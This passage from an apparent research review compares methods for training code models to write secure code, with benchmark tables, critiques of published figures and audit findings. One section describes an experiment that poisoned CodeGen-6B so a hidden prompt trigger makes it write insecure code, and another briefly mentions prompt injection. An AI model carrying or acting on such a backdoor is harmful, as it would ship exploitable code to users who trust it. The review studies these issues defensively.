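Wang and colleagues later tested the 32-billion-weight PurpCode model on all five of CWEval's languages. It produced code that was both working and secure 30.9% of the time, half the rate of their own best model. Wang's team was comparing a competitor's model with its own, and the starting models account for much of the difference, since QwQ scored 48.2% before any security training. PurpCode's training also concentrated on Python. On BaxBench, PurpCode scored 18.4%, compared with 17.3% for Qwen 32B-D after SecPI. SecPI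 required far fewer resources, but it relied on models that other developers had already taught to reason.

### Rewarding code that a trained judge considers secure

PurpCode had to group thousands of programs for analysis because starting CodeGuru separately for each one was too slow. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* replaces the analyser with a language model judge. In this method, called SecCoderX, the judge reasons, while the three small models being trained answer directly.

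The judge is Qwen3-8B, which the researchers trained on collections of real vulnerabilities. For each program, it works out what the code does, considers which weaknesses might apply and checks for them in turn. It is also given the CWE that the request was meant to elicit, which raised its accuracy. On four detection tests, its average recall was 81% and its average precision was 59%, so about four in ten of its warnings were false. It slightly outperformed GPT-4.1 overall. During training, the code-writing model would earn a reward for any vulnerability that the judge missed.

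The researchers had no functional tests for their 24,000 requests, so they rewarded each new answer for resembling the one the model gave before training:

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The format score is 1 if the answer presents its code properly. The security score is 2 if the judge doesn't find the target weakness and 0 if it does. The length score is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The similarity score measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1.

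| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Secure, similar length, similarity of 0.8 | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6 |
| Insecure, similar length | 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Empty, so the judge finds no weakness | 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3 |

An empty program therefore scores lower than an insecure one. But if the original answer didn't work, the model still earns a reward for staying close to it.

The researchers gave each secure program credit for the share of functional tests it passed, so their score is a little more generous than the working-and-secure rate.

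| Model | CyberSecEval | CWEval |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama-7B | 21.0% → 25.8% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.5% → 29.5% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.0% → 37.3% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

The paper reports a relative improvement of about 10%, or 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points averaged over the two benchmarks. The gains are less certain on CyberSecEval because it has no functional tests and the researchers instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the programs met the request. On CWEval, one of the three models got slightly worse.

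For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, removing the security reward cut the average gain from 3.4 points to 0.8, so most of the gain came from the judge's verdicts. Removing the similarity reward made the code more secure but less functional, and raised the combined score by half a point. The gains are small, but SafeCoder and ProSec lowered the average scores of all three models in the same tests.

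### What laboratories report about released models

SecPI, PurpCode and SecCoderX are research projects, and the leading laboratories' statements about security training mostly concern goals other than writing secure code. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model that it did not specifically train for cyber tasks, and thinks any skill at them comes from the model's general progress. It gives a similar account of Claude Sonnet 5. Both statements come from introductions to tests of skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so they leave open whether Anthropic also trained the models to write secure code.

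OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) describes safety training for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model. The training covers harmful tasks and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI reported that it had trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. Refusing such requests is a different skill from writing secure code, and PurpCode's developers trained the two with separate requests and checks. OpenAI's statements therefore can't explain why its recent models write more secure code than their predecessors.

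## Which classes of weakness respond to training

Security training can nearly eliminate one weakness and leave another as common as before, and an average score hides the difference. Researchers disagree about which weaknesses are hard to train away and why. Training on one weakness sometimes reduces others too. This happens much more reliably when the model learns to look for weaknesses before writing code than when it learns from secure programs.

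### Seven small-update methods

*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of training a small added part while the original weights stay fixed: LoRA, prefix tuning, prompt tuning, IA3, SVEN, and one variant each of LoRA and prompt tuning. The methods were tested on eight open models with 1 to 16 billion weights, which are now well out of date.

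The training data came from a public collection of about 150,000 Python files. Lee and colleagues screened the files with three analysers, Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk. About 76% passed, and automatic repairs fixed another 5%. Three security experts then spent three weeks reviewing and repairing the 17,907 files that still looked vulnerable. This left 140,668 programs for training.

Each model received 81 prompts covering 13 weaknesses and generated one program per prompt at each of six temperatures, for a total of 486 programs. The main score was the share of these programs that compiled and passed the analysers. Prompt tuning scored highest for seven of the eight models. It raised the score of CodeGen2-16B, the best of them, from 67.3% to 80.9%.

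Prompt tuning and prefix tuning reduced SQL injection (CWE-89) and command injection (CWE-78) by about 92%, but barely changed path traversal (CWE-22) or hard-coded passwords (CWE-798). Lee and colleagues give no counts for individual weaknesses, so it is unclear how many programs the 92% represents. The 81 prompts were spread unevenly across 13 weaknesses, with an average of only about six each.

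"Secure" here means that a program passed static analysers, not that it withstood attempted attacks, which nobody tried. Bandit and Snyk screened the training data and also scored the results, and CodeQL identified the weaknesses. Lee and colleagues checked functionality mostly on separate programming exercises, where scores stayed about the same or rose slightly after prompt tuning.

The size of the overall gain is also in doubt. Lee and colleagues publish a second set of scores, broken down by temperature. Each of the six temperatures had 81 programs, so a model's six scores should average to its score in the main results, but they don't. For CodeGen2-16B after prompt tuning, the six scores average 71.4%, while the main results give 80.9%. Across the eight models, the average gain from prompt tuning is 13.6 percentage points in the main results and 8.4 in the breakdown. At temperature 0,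 prompt tuning lowered the scores of six of the eight models.

### Recognisable patterns and context

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference between weaknesses to how easy each is to recognise. SQL injection and command injection follow familiar code patterns, which a model can learn to avoid. They argue that path traversal and hard-coded passwords involve text of varying length whose safety depends on the application, so a model has to understand the context.

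This explanation is more convincing for passwords than for file paths. A program that needs a password has to get it from somewhere, and a model completing one function may not know where the project keeps its secrets. But path traversal often has a standard fix too, as one of Lee and colleagues' own examples shows:

```python
# Open to path traversal
return flask.send_file(data_dir + file_name)

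# Safe
return flask.send_from_directory(data_dir, file_name)
```

The second function rejects any file name that leads outside the folder. The model only has to choose a different library call, much as it does when it replaces a joined SQL string with a parameterised query. SQL injection also involves user text of varying length, so this kind of input can't distinguish the two groups.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Lee and colleagues poisoned CodeGen-6B by adding training examples designed to make it write insecure code when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. They then applied each training method and tested the results with nine triggering prompts for each of four weaknesses.

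| Weakness | Insecure programs, poisoned model | After prefix tuning | After prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 6 of 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 5 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
| SQL injection | 3 of 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe data loading | 5 of 9 | 1 | 0 |

In this test, path traversal fell by half or more, while SQL injection, which is supposed to be easier to fix, became slightly more common. The test used only nine prompts per weakness, and removing a habit that was deliberately trained into a model may differ from correcting one it picked up in ordinary training. Still, the results don't suggest that path traversal is inherently harder to fix than SQL injection.

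SafeCoder's results are stronger evidence against that idea. SafeCoder trains on pairs of insecure and fixed programs and concentrates on the tokens that changed. The SafeCoder paper tests StarCoder-1B on five path traversal tasks in four languages. After ordinary tuning, the model's code was secure 0% of the time on three tasks, and 15% and 74% of the time on the other two. After SafeCoder training, it was secure at least 99% of the time on all five, according to CodeQL.

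The training data may therefore matter more than the type of weakness. Most of Lee and colleagues' programs had no insecure version to show which line mattered. The analysers also found fewer cases of path traversal than of SQL injection in the original files, so the repaired files contained fewer examples of path traversal fixes. Since analysers often fail to detect missing checks, some of the "secure" training programs may still have allowed path traversal. Lee and colleagues tested none of these explanations.

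A weakness can persist after training even when its fix follows a simple pattern and appears throughout the training data. In an experiment with C code, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025, *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*) used prefix tuning to train StarCoder2-7B on 33,975 automatically repaired programs, then counted the weaknesses CodeQL found in the code it wrote for 68 prompts.

| Weakness | Before training | After training |
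|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow (CWE-119, 120 and 121) | 17 | 1 |
| Memory leak (CWE-401) | 8 | 5 |
| Unchecked return value (CWE-252) | 5 | 6 |
| All weaknesses | 44 | 27 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Little came from unchecked return values, where a program typically asks for memory and uses it without checking that the system granted the request. The usual repair was one short line that tests for an empty pointer, so it should be easy to learn. The automatic repairs had also removed more than 68,000 of these mistakes from the original files, compared with fewer than 1,000 buffer overflows. However, they had also fixed about 23,500 out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), which are closely related to overflows.

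The comparison is a little biased against the trained model, because CodeQL counted weaknesses only in programs that compiled, and 54 of the trained model's programs compiled, up from 35 before training. Per compiled program, unchecked return values became slightly less common, but the drop was much smaller than for buffer overflows.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (May 2026, revised December) used larger and more recent models in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. They tested GPT-5 only with prompts because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it.

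The test had ten unfinished web programs, each aimed at one weakness, in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. For each language, the researchers wrote 54 secure examples and fine-tuned every model on them. They compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt: one that showed the model an insecure program to avoid, one with a checklist of security practices, and one the model had written to encourage secure code. They scored the results with CodeQL, an extra script for Go and a manual check.

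Fine-tuning lowered the total severity of the weaknesses by about 80% on average, but it was much less successful at removing them completely. The next table covers the four fine-tuned models and counts each task in each language as one case.

| Method | Cases where every original weakness disappeared | Cases where a new weakness appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41% | 11% |
| Prompt written by the model | 30% | 20% |
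| Security checklist | 27% | 22% |
| Insecure example | 18% | 19% |

Some cases are in both columns, because a model could remove the original weakness and add another. Most models added improper input validation (CWE-20) more often than any other weakness. Models also added regular expressions meant to clean up user input, but an attacker could make these extremely slow to run (CWE-1333).

All four fine-tuned models stopped producing SQL injection and unsafe data loading (CWE-502). Path traversal fell by 87% for Gemini and 62% for GPT-4.1, and command injection fell by 82% for Gemini and 89% for o4-mini. Improper input validation responded least, falling by only 33% for o4-mini.

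The results also varied by language. These are averages for the four fine-tuned models, and the best prompt is the one the model wrote for itself.

| Language | Fall in insecure programs, fine-tuning | Fall in insecure programs, best prompt | Functional tests passed, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 87% | 64% | 86% → 71% |
| Python | 80% | 73% | 92% → 90% |
| JavaScript | 51% | 25% | 95% → 85% |
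| Java | 41% | 20% | 90% → 94% |

Go had the largest security gain but also the largest loss of working code, so some of its programs may have become secure because they no longer worked. In Python, fine-tuning was only slightly better than a good prompt. GPT-6 Sol wrote the functional tests, and Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues caution that these may not cover everything the programs should do.

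The Java and JavaScript results may look worse than they are because of how CodeQL counts improper input validation (CWE-20). This weakness accounted for 43% of the findings in Java and 44% in JavaScript before any attempt to fix them. In two of the published examples, the line marked as CWE-20 passes a user's name or email address to a parameterised query. Parameterised queries are the recommended defence against SQL injection, so a model could write the right query and still have its program counted as insecure. Some of the "new" weaknesses could have the same cause.

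The fine-tuned models also had an advantage because their training examples covered the same ten tasks as the test. To check how much this mattered, the researchers wrote three new tasks for weaknesses that were in the training data. For GPT-4.1 in Python, severity fell by 83% on the new tasks and 74% on the originals they replaced. For the DeepSeek model in Java, it fell by 61% on the new tasks and 79% on the originals. The models had therefore learned more than how to complete the ten original tasks, though three tasks can't show how much severity would fall in real projects.

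### Weaknesses missing from the training data

The SafeCoder paper tested whether the method's improvements extended to weaknesses absent from the training data. Its 15 Python test tasks covered ten such weaknesses, including log injection (CWE-117), hard-coded passwords and server-side request forgery (CWE-918). The table shows how often the generated code was secure.

| Model | Ordinary tuning | SafeCoder |
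|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| Code Llama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Phi-2 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% |

Of the four models tested on weaknesses absent from SafeCoder's training data, only Mistral improved noticeably. All four gained between 21 and 29 percentage points on the main test, which covered weaknesses that were in the training data. The SafeCoder paper concludes that the method does not generalise well across weaknesses.

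SecPI, which trains models on a teacher's reasoning about security, did better. Wang and colleagues sorted weaknesses into two groups, 27 related to injection and 15 related to memory safety. They trained QwQ 32B on problems from one group and tested it on CWEval tasks from the other. They excluded any training problem that also involved a weakness from the test group.

QwQ improved in both directions, and by more when it trained on memory safety and was tested on injection. But the exact scores are unreliable. For the model trained on injection, the published table gives a working-and-secure rate of 73.3% on memory safety tasks, but lists only 51.3% of its working code as secure. This is impossible, because the first figure is the second multiplied by the share of programs that work, so it can't be larger. Swapping the two rows would make the figures possible but would not match the paper's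 abstract, which reports that QwQ wrote working and secure code 9.9% more often on the memory safety tasks. The table gives that gain as 8.9 points.

The two groups may also overlap. The injection group includes improper input validation, a very broad entry that can also lead to memory errors. Wang and colleagues sorted the problems, rather than the traces, by weakness. The teacher considers several possible weaknesses for each problem, so a trace for an injection problem could still discuss memory safety. In that case, the improvement would be just as useful, but the model would have seen some reasoning about the weaknesses in the test.

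Hasan and colleagues' LPO experiment in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* also supports the idea that analysing the task first helps a model generalise. Their StarCoder2 model, which wrote a short security analysis before each program, kept most of its improvement on weaknesses missing from its training data, at least according to static analysers. They did not test whether the model would generalise without the analysis.

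Other methods also vary in how well they generalise. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* tests methods that correct particular mistakes by changing selected weights. These often worked better on the weaknesses used for the edits than on 17 others, though the edited models still improved somewhat on those. CoSec, which steers the model with a second model, helped less than editing on the first group but did as well as the original model or slightly better on the other 17.

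*SecureVibe* (2026) reports improvements on weaknesses whose exact CWE numbers were missing from the training data. Its tests included 78 SusVibes tasks involving 48 such weaknesses, and 140 BaxBench tasks involving three, including log injection. A version trained with security hints generalised best on SusVibes, where the model adds features to existing projects. A version trained with reinforcement learning did better on BaxBench. However, these weaknesses may not be new to the model, because the training data can still contain a parent or child CWE entry that describes nearly the same mistake.

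Covering many weaknesses in the training data doesn't guarantee a general improvement either. In *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on C and C++ code covering 110 weaknesses raised the number of vulnerabilities in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's test programs from 30 to 58. A method called tree-like self-play brought the number down to 26. Some of the 40 weaknesses in the test may well have been among the 110 in the training data, although the paper presents them as unseen.

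### From one language to another

SecPI's training problems were all in Python, so Wang and colleagues could test whether the improvement carried over to CWEval's tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go. D again marks models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers.

| Model | Gain in working-and-secure rate, other languages | Gain in secure share of working code, other languages |
|---|---|---|
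| QwQ 32B | 14.0 points | 31.0 points |
| Qwen 14B-D | 6.1 points | 23.7 points |
| Qwen 32B-D | 5.3 points | 19.2 points |
| Llama 70B-D | 4.5 points | 18.5 points |

QwQ gained as much in the other languages as on the whole benchmark. Llama's working-and-secure rate rose by 8.4 points on the whole benchmark, so Llama must have gained considerably more in Python than elsewhere. For all four models, the secure share rose much more than the working-and-secure rate, partly because fewer of the models' programs worked after training.

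Training on pairs of programs carries over to other languages less predictably. In one experiment, SafeCoder's developers trained StarCoder-1B only on SVEN's pairs, which are in Python, C and C++, then tested it in other languages on weaknesses those pairs cover. Each row in the table is a single task, and the figures are the share of programs that CodeQL classified as secure.

| Task | Ordinary tuning | SVEN's pairs only | All of SafeCoder's pairs |
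|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal, JavaScript | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Path traversal, Ruby | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Path traversal, Java | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Command injection, JavaScript | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Command injection, Ruby | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting, JavaScript | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting, Go | 0% | 58% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting, Java | 16% | 92% | 100% |

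The model sometimes applied a lesson from one language almost perfectly in another and sometimes not at all. A small model may know from Python that a file name needs checking, but not know which Ruby function does it or not connect that function with the Python fix. SafeCoder's full dataset, which includes examples in these languages, closed nearly all the gaps.

Lee and colleagues also tested Java, but they trained Code Llama on Java code first, so their experiment doesn't measure transfer between languages. Prompt tuning raised the share of Code Llama's programs that compiled and passed the security check from 51.9% to 56.6%, a gain of 4.7 points, compared with the 16.7 points they reported for the same model in Python.

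### One dataset for each weakness, or general training

For small models that learn from examples of secure code, the evidence supports collecting data for each weakness, and often for each language. SafeCoder worked well on the cases its training pairs covered but had little effect on others. Broad coverage is hard to achieve because real fixes for some weaknesses are rare. Adding data can also cause new problems, as when SafeCoder's additional pairs made StarCoder-1B worse at writing database queries in Go.

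Training data can apparently be less specific for reasoning models, since SecPI made QwQ's working code more secure even when the training problems posed no obvious security risk. But problems with real risks helped more. The trained model's reasoning traces also still missed about half of the weaknesses that CWEval targets, so data aimed at particular failures could still help.

The difference between the two approaches may come partly from their models. SafeCoder's models date from 2023 and had at most seven billion parameters, while SecPI's had 14 to 70 billion and could already reason. A larger model is more likely to have learned the defence for a weakness that its security training never mentioned, so the training only has to get it to use that defence. Separating the effect of the model from that of the training would require training the same model both ways and testing it on the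 same unseen weaknesses, which none of these studies did.

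## Retesting a repaired model for working code and reworded requests

Researchers who published repairs seldom tested whether the same program was both secure and working. They also often used clear, cooperative prompts, so they couldn't tell whether a model would still write secure code if a user worded the request differently.

In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (January 2026), Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues made both checks on three methods: SVEN, applied to CodeGen; SafeCoder, applied to Code Llama-7B; and *PromSec* (2024). PromSec leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo writes a program, a static analyser looks for weaknesses, and a separate network repairs them. GPT-3.5 then turns the repaired program into a new request and answers it. The cycle repeats until the analyser finds no weaknesses or the system reaches a limit.

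### Rewording the requests

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the comments and descriptions in each request. Some versions became a learner's informal question, some kept only one comment, and others reversed the security advice. For PromSec, they also added unused code. They first measured security with the tool each method originally used, which was CodeQL for SVEN and SafeCoder, and Bandit for PromSec. The table shows the share of code that passed.

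| Change to the request | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 89.0% | 88% |
| Security advice reversed | 80.6% | 80.6% | 95% |
| Informal question | About 85% | 86.3% | 90% |
| One comment left, as a short question | About 92% | 86.4% | Not tested |

Rewording the requests lowered SVEN's score by up to 13 percentage points and SafeCoder's by up to 8. The largest drops came from reversing the advice in the comments, which changes what the request means. If a comment includes an instruction to skip a check, a model that writes insecure code is following it, so this tests whether the model resists bad advice. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to word the informal questions in ways likely to lead to the weakness, so those weren't neutral paraphrases. Reducing the comments is closer to a neutral change, and it lowered SafeCoder's score by less than three points.

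Four of the five researchers later took a milder view of one of these results. In *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), they describe SafeCoder's fall from 89.0% to 86.3% as "minor sensitivity rather than severe brittleness".

It's also unclear how much of each repair's benefit disappeared, because the unrepaired models weren't tested on the reworded requests. Both repaired models scored 80.6%, still well above the 59.1% for CodeGen and 66.6% for Code Llama that the original papers reported without security training. Rewording might have made the unrepaired models less secure too, since small changes to the surrounding text had large effects on Copilot in 2021.

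SVEN's insecure prefix pushes the model towards vulnerable code. When the advice was reversed, the share of secure code under this prefix rose from 35.2% to 46.3%. Rewording therefore weakened both prefixes and moved the results closer to CodeGen's original rate, so the prefixes seem to depend partly on the kind of prompt they were trained with.

PromSec's score rose with every change, reaching 98% when the researchers added unused functions. They suggest that more complicated requests trigger extra rounds of repair. But they suspected that PromSec was learning to pass Bandit's checks, so they tested whether the code worked.

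### Testing function and security together

For the joint test, the audit used CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose tests check both whether a program works and whether it has the targeted weakness. SVEN and SafeCoder each made ten attempts to complete each of 67 unfinished programs. The researchers counted an empty answer as a failure.

| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Passed the tests, original request | Passed, advice reversed | Passed, informal question |
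|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

CodeQL's scores were 7 to 22 times as high as the test results, largely because it passed programs that didn't work. With the original requests, 46.0% of SVEN's expected programs failed to run correctly, as did 37.0% of SafeCoder's and 60.0% of PromSec's.

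In one task, PromSec was asked to complete a function that reads data from a web request. Its version treated the request as a Python dictionary and crashed on the first test, yet CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. In another, PromSec wrote a script that correctly created a 2,048-bit encryption key, but it failed the tests because the task required a function named `create_private_key`. A programmer could fix that quickly, so the 60.0% includes some nearly finished work as well as useless code.

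PromSec lost most of its working and secure programs when the requests changed, although CodeQL still passed more than 99% of its output. Much of SafeCoder's drop on informal questions, from 3.0% to 1.3%, came instead from empty answers: it answered only 45.7% of those requests, compared with 73.4% of the originals. That drop is also only from about 20 programs to about nine, and with ten attempts per task, one or two tasks could account for it.

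### Problems with the audit

The audit's main results use Tessa and colleagues' consensus score, which counts a program only if it passes the tests and CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classify it as secure. Because this rule is stricter than the tests alone, the consensus score should never be higher than the test-only score, but it always is.

| Method and request | Passed the tests | Consensus score | Secure according to GPT-4o |
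|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, original | 5.8% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| SVEN, advice reversed | 1.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| SVEN, informal question | 2.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| SafeCoder, original | 3.0% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| SafeCoder, advice reversed | 2.8% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| SafeCoder, informal question | 1.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| PromSec, original | 13.3% | 15.5% | 20.6% |
| PromSec, advice reversed | 3.1% | 17.6% | 26.7% |
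| PromSec, informal question | 4.8% | 15.2% | 17.5% |

For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus score is almost identical to GPT-4o's in all six cases. The consensus calculation probably left out the tests, so it mostly reflected the judge that flagged the most problems. As a result, the paper's summary overstates how well the methods worked. It reports that 3% to 17% of programs remained working and secure after rewording, but that range comes from the consensus scores. In the tests, the range was 1.3% to 4.8%.

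Some of the tests, however, may be too demanding. The audit reproduces one for a function that reads a login token. The request is to load the token with cPickle, an unsafe data loader, but the test supplies a token in JSON, a safer format, and requires the function to check a signature. A program that followed the request would fail. A safe program that raised an error for a forged token would also fail, because the test requires the function to return a sentence saying that an exception has been raised.

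The models were also poor at programming. Even the largest CodeGen model, with 6.1 billion weights, solved only 18.6% of HumanEval's exercises without SVEN. The audit doesn't show how the same repairs would affect current models.

The audit's most serious gap is that it didn't run any unrepaired model on the joint test. It compares SVEN with the original CodeGen only on HumanEval, so CodeGen without SVEN might have scored either 2% or 10% on CodeSecEval. The researchers conclude that the security methods damaged the models' ability to write working code, but their results can't distinguish such damage from the effects of weak models, hard tasks or faulty tests.

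### Comparing repaired models with the originals

Dai and colleagues had already made this comparison in 2025, on two sets of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. BigCodeBench comes with functional tests. SecCodePLT had none, so the researchers had a language model write test inputs and ran the reference solutions on them to get the expected results. They counted a working program as secure if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found nothing. These are the results for PromSec with two commercial models.

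| Model and tasks | Working, before and after PromSec | Working and secure, before and after PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, BigCodeBench | 50.8% → 31.7% | 32.2% → 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, BigCodeBench | 60.4% → 46.2% | 37.7% → 35.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, SecCodePLT | 5.7% → 6.0% | 3.1% → 3.2% |
| GPT-4o, SecCodePLT | 8.7% → 7.3% | 4.0% → 3.5% |

On BigCodeBench, PromSec reduced the amount of working code, and GPT-3.5 lost about a quarter of its working and secure programs. PromSec's own functionality test found no such damage, but it covered only 20 code bases. But an audit needs a baseline, because GPT-4o scored only 4.0% on SecCodePLT without any repair, about as low as SVEN and SafeCoder scored in the audit.

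The open models generally did worse after repair too. On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all lowered the share of code that was both working and secure. CodeGuard+ raised it for Code Llama and Mistral but lowered it for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and StarCoder-1B. CodeGuard+ also had an advantage, because Dai and colleagues used the analysers' findings on the original code to specify which weaknesses it should avoid.

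They then followed individual tasks to see what had changed. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had originally written roughly 146 programs for BigCodeBench that worked but contained a weakness. The table shows how many of these became secure but stopped working, and how many of those failed because the new version left out the vulnerable code.

| Method | Became secure but stopped working | Of these, vulnerable code left out |
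|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% |

Of the model's programs that already worked and had no detected weakness, 28% stopped working with SafeCoder and 70% with PromSec. Some might also have failed if the original model had tried the same tasks again, and these figures leave out tasks that only the repaired model solved. The overall fall in the share of programs that both worked and were secure is therefore better evidence of harm.

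Repairs occasionally introduced a weakness. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B originally copied a spreadsheet safely by reading it and saving the contents under a new name. With CodeGuard+, it pasted the file names into a system command, which allows command injection (CWE-78). Across the models and methods, about 4% of originally secure programs became insecure on BigCodeBench and 7% on SecCodePLT.

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024), which introduced CodeGuard+, compared SVEN with the original CodeGen on 33 prompts testing weaknesses covered by SVEN's training data. On 11 of them, SVEN produced code that was both working and secure less often than CodeGen, even though its security score was at least as high. In one cross-site scripting task, all of SVEN's programs were secure, compared with 22.8% of CodeGen's, but only 4% were both working and secure, compared with 18% of CodeGen's.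 SVEN often left a database query unfinished. On the other 22 prompts, it did at least as well as CodeGen.

All of these comparisons use static analysers to judge security. SafeCoder also did poorly on CWEval, which attacks the finished programs: it lowered the share of code that was both working and secure for Code Llama-7B and a newer Qwen model. The larger models that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues fine-tuned lost the most working code in Go.

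### General programming ability

Security training can also affect requests that have nothing to do with security. To measure this for SecPI, Wang and colleagues tested models on competition-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using only problems newer than the models' training data. They report that scores changed by between -6.8 and +2 percentage points. By comparison, they report that a security prompt lowered the scores of two OpenAI reasoning models, o4-mini by 4.1 points and o3 by 6.2. They conclude that training preserves programming ability better than prompting does.

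The full results don't clearly support that conclusion, because Wang and colleagues also gave security prompts to the four models they trained.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | General reminder | Structured prompt | After SecPI, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 59.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 53.2% | 54.4% | 52.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 52.0% | 46.2% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
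| Llama 70B-D | 53.8% | 52.3% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| o4-mini | 73.1% | 69.0% | Not tested | Not trained |
| o3 | 59.4% | 52.3% | Not tested | Not trained |

For the four models tested with both training and prompts, training lowered scores by about 2.5 points on average, the general reminder by 2.0 and the structured prompt by 0.9. Training did better than either prompt for two models and worse for the other two. The models attempted each problem only once, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The table shows a fall of 7.0 points for Qwen 14B-D and 7.1 for o3, which differs slightly from the paper's main text.

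QwQ's score fell from around 60% to about 52% with the first 437 training examples, then stayed roughly level as further examples continued to improve security. It lost 6.8 points when trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and only 3.6 when trained on its own, but training on its own reasoning also improved security less. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning, as QwQ was, lose more from further training.

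General coding exercises can miss damage that appears in security-related tasks. After SecPI, Qwen 32B-D gained two points on LiveCodeBench, but its share of working programs on CWEval fell by about ten points. A model may still solve coding puzzles but add checks that break a web page or a file handler.

Training doesn't always reduce general ability. ProSec, which includes pairs for ordinary tasks to protect that ability, raised average exercise scores. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because its tasks were harder than ordinary training examples. The gains were uneven. On one set of exercises, Phi-3-mini's JavaScript score rose from 37.8% to 50.1%, while its Java score fell from 41.2% to 39.3%.

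Li and colleagues trained two models on vulnerability fixes and retested them on the C++ exercises. Code Llama solved 12.0% before training, and the versions trained with LoRA solved between 10.7% and 12.0%. CodeGen2's score fell from 9.9% to 9.1% after training on whole files, 7.3% after training on blocks, and 7.1% after training on functions. Training on functions and blocks also produced CodeGen2's most secure code, so making its code more secure may have made it less likely to work.

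### What a claim of repair needs

Tessa and colleagues and Dai and colleagues agree on two requirements. Researchers should test the same programs for function and security, and they shouldn't rely on a single analyser. The audit adds several more:

- State what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to change.
- Test requests with different wording, missing details and misleading comments.
- Report results for each weakness and each kind of rewording, and count empty answers.
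- Check a language-model judge against tests and human reviewers before relying on its verdicts.

Tessa and colleagues also ask researchers to check whether the test tasks appeared in the model's training data, and to test larger models before assuming that a small model's results apply to them.

Their advice on combining several tools is harder to apply. The audit recommends rejecting a program if any tool flags it, but then one tool with many false alarms can determine the whole score, as GPT-4o apparently did. The later paper reserves that rule for high-stakes uses and allows a weighted vote elsewhere.

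Neither of their lists includes running the same tests on the unrepaired model. Dai and colleagues included that comparison, and without it a low score can't be attributed to the repair. Tests with reworded requests need the same control, because without the original model's results on those requests, we can't tell how much of the improvement remains.

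## Whether repairs survive further training and new model versions

A company might fine-tune a repaired model on its own data, merge it with another model or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Each of these changes the weights, so it could undo the repair. No published study appears to have tested this directly for security-tuned code models. In the closest experiment, further training removed most of the improvement from one model but left others more secure than before.

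### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would be to repair a model, train it further on something other than security, and then measure the same weaknesses again. Researchers call the loss of earlier learning during later training "catastrophic forgetting".

The test would also need a copy of the original model that received the further training but not the repair. Suppose the repair raises the original model's working-and-secure rate from 40% to 60%, and further training then lowers it to 55%. If the same training raises the unrepaired copy from 40% to 50%, the repair's advantage has shrunk from 20 points to 5, although the repaired model's own score fell only 5 points. A rise like the copy's is plausible, because ordinary instruction tuning made the models in the SafeCoder study 3 to 10 points more secure.

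### Editing a model, then training it on ordinary code

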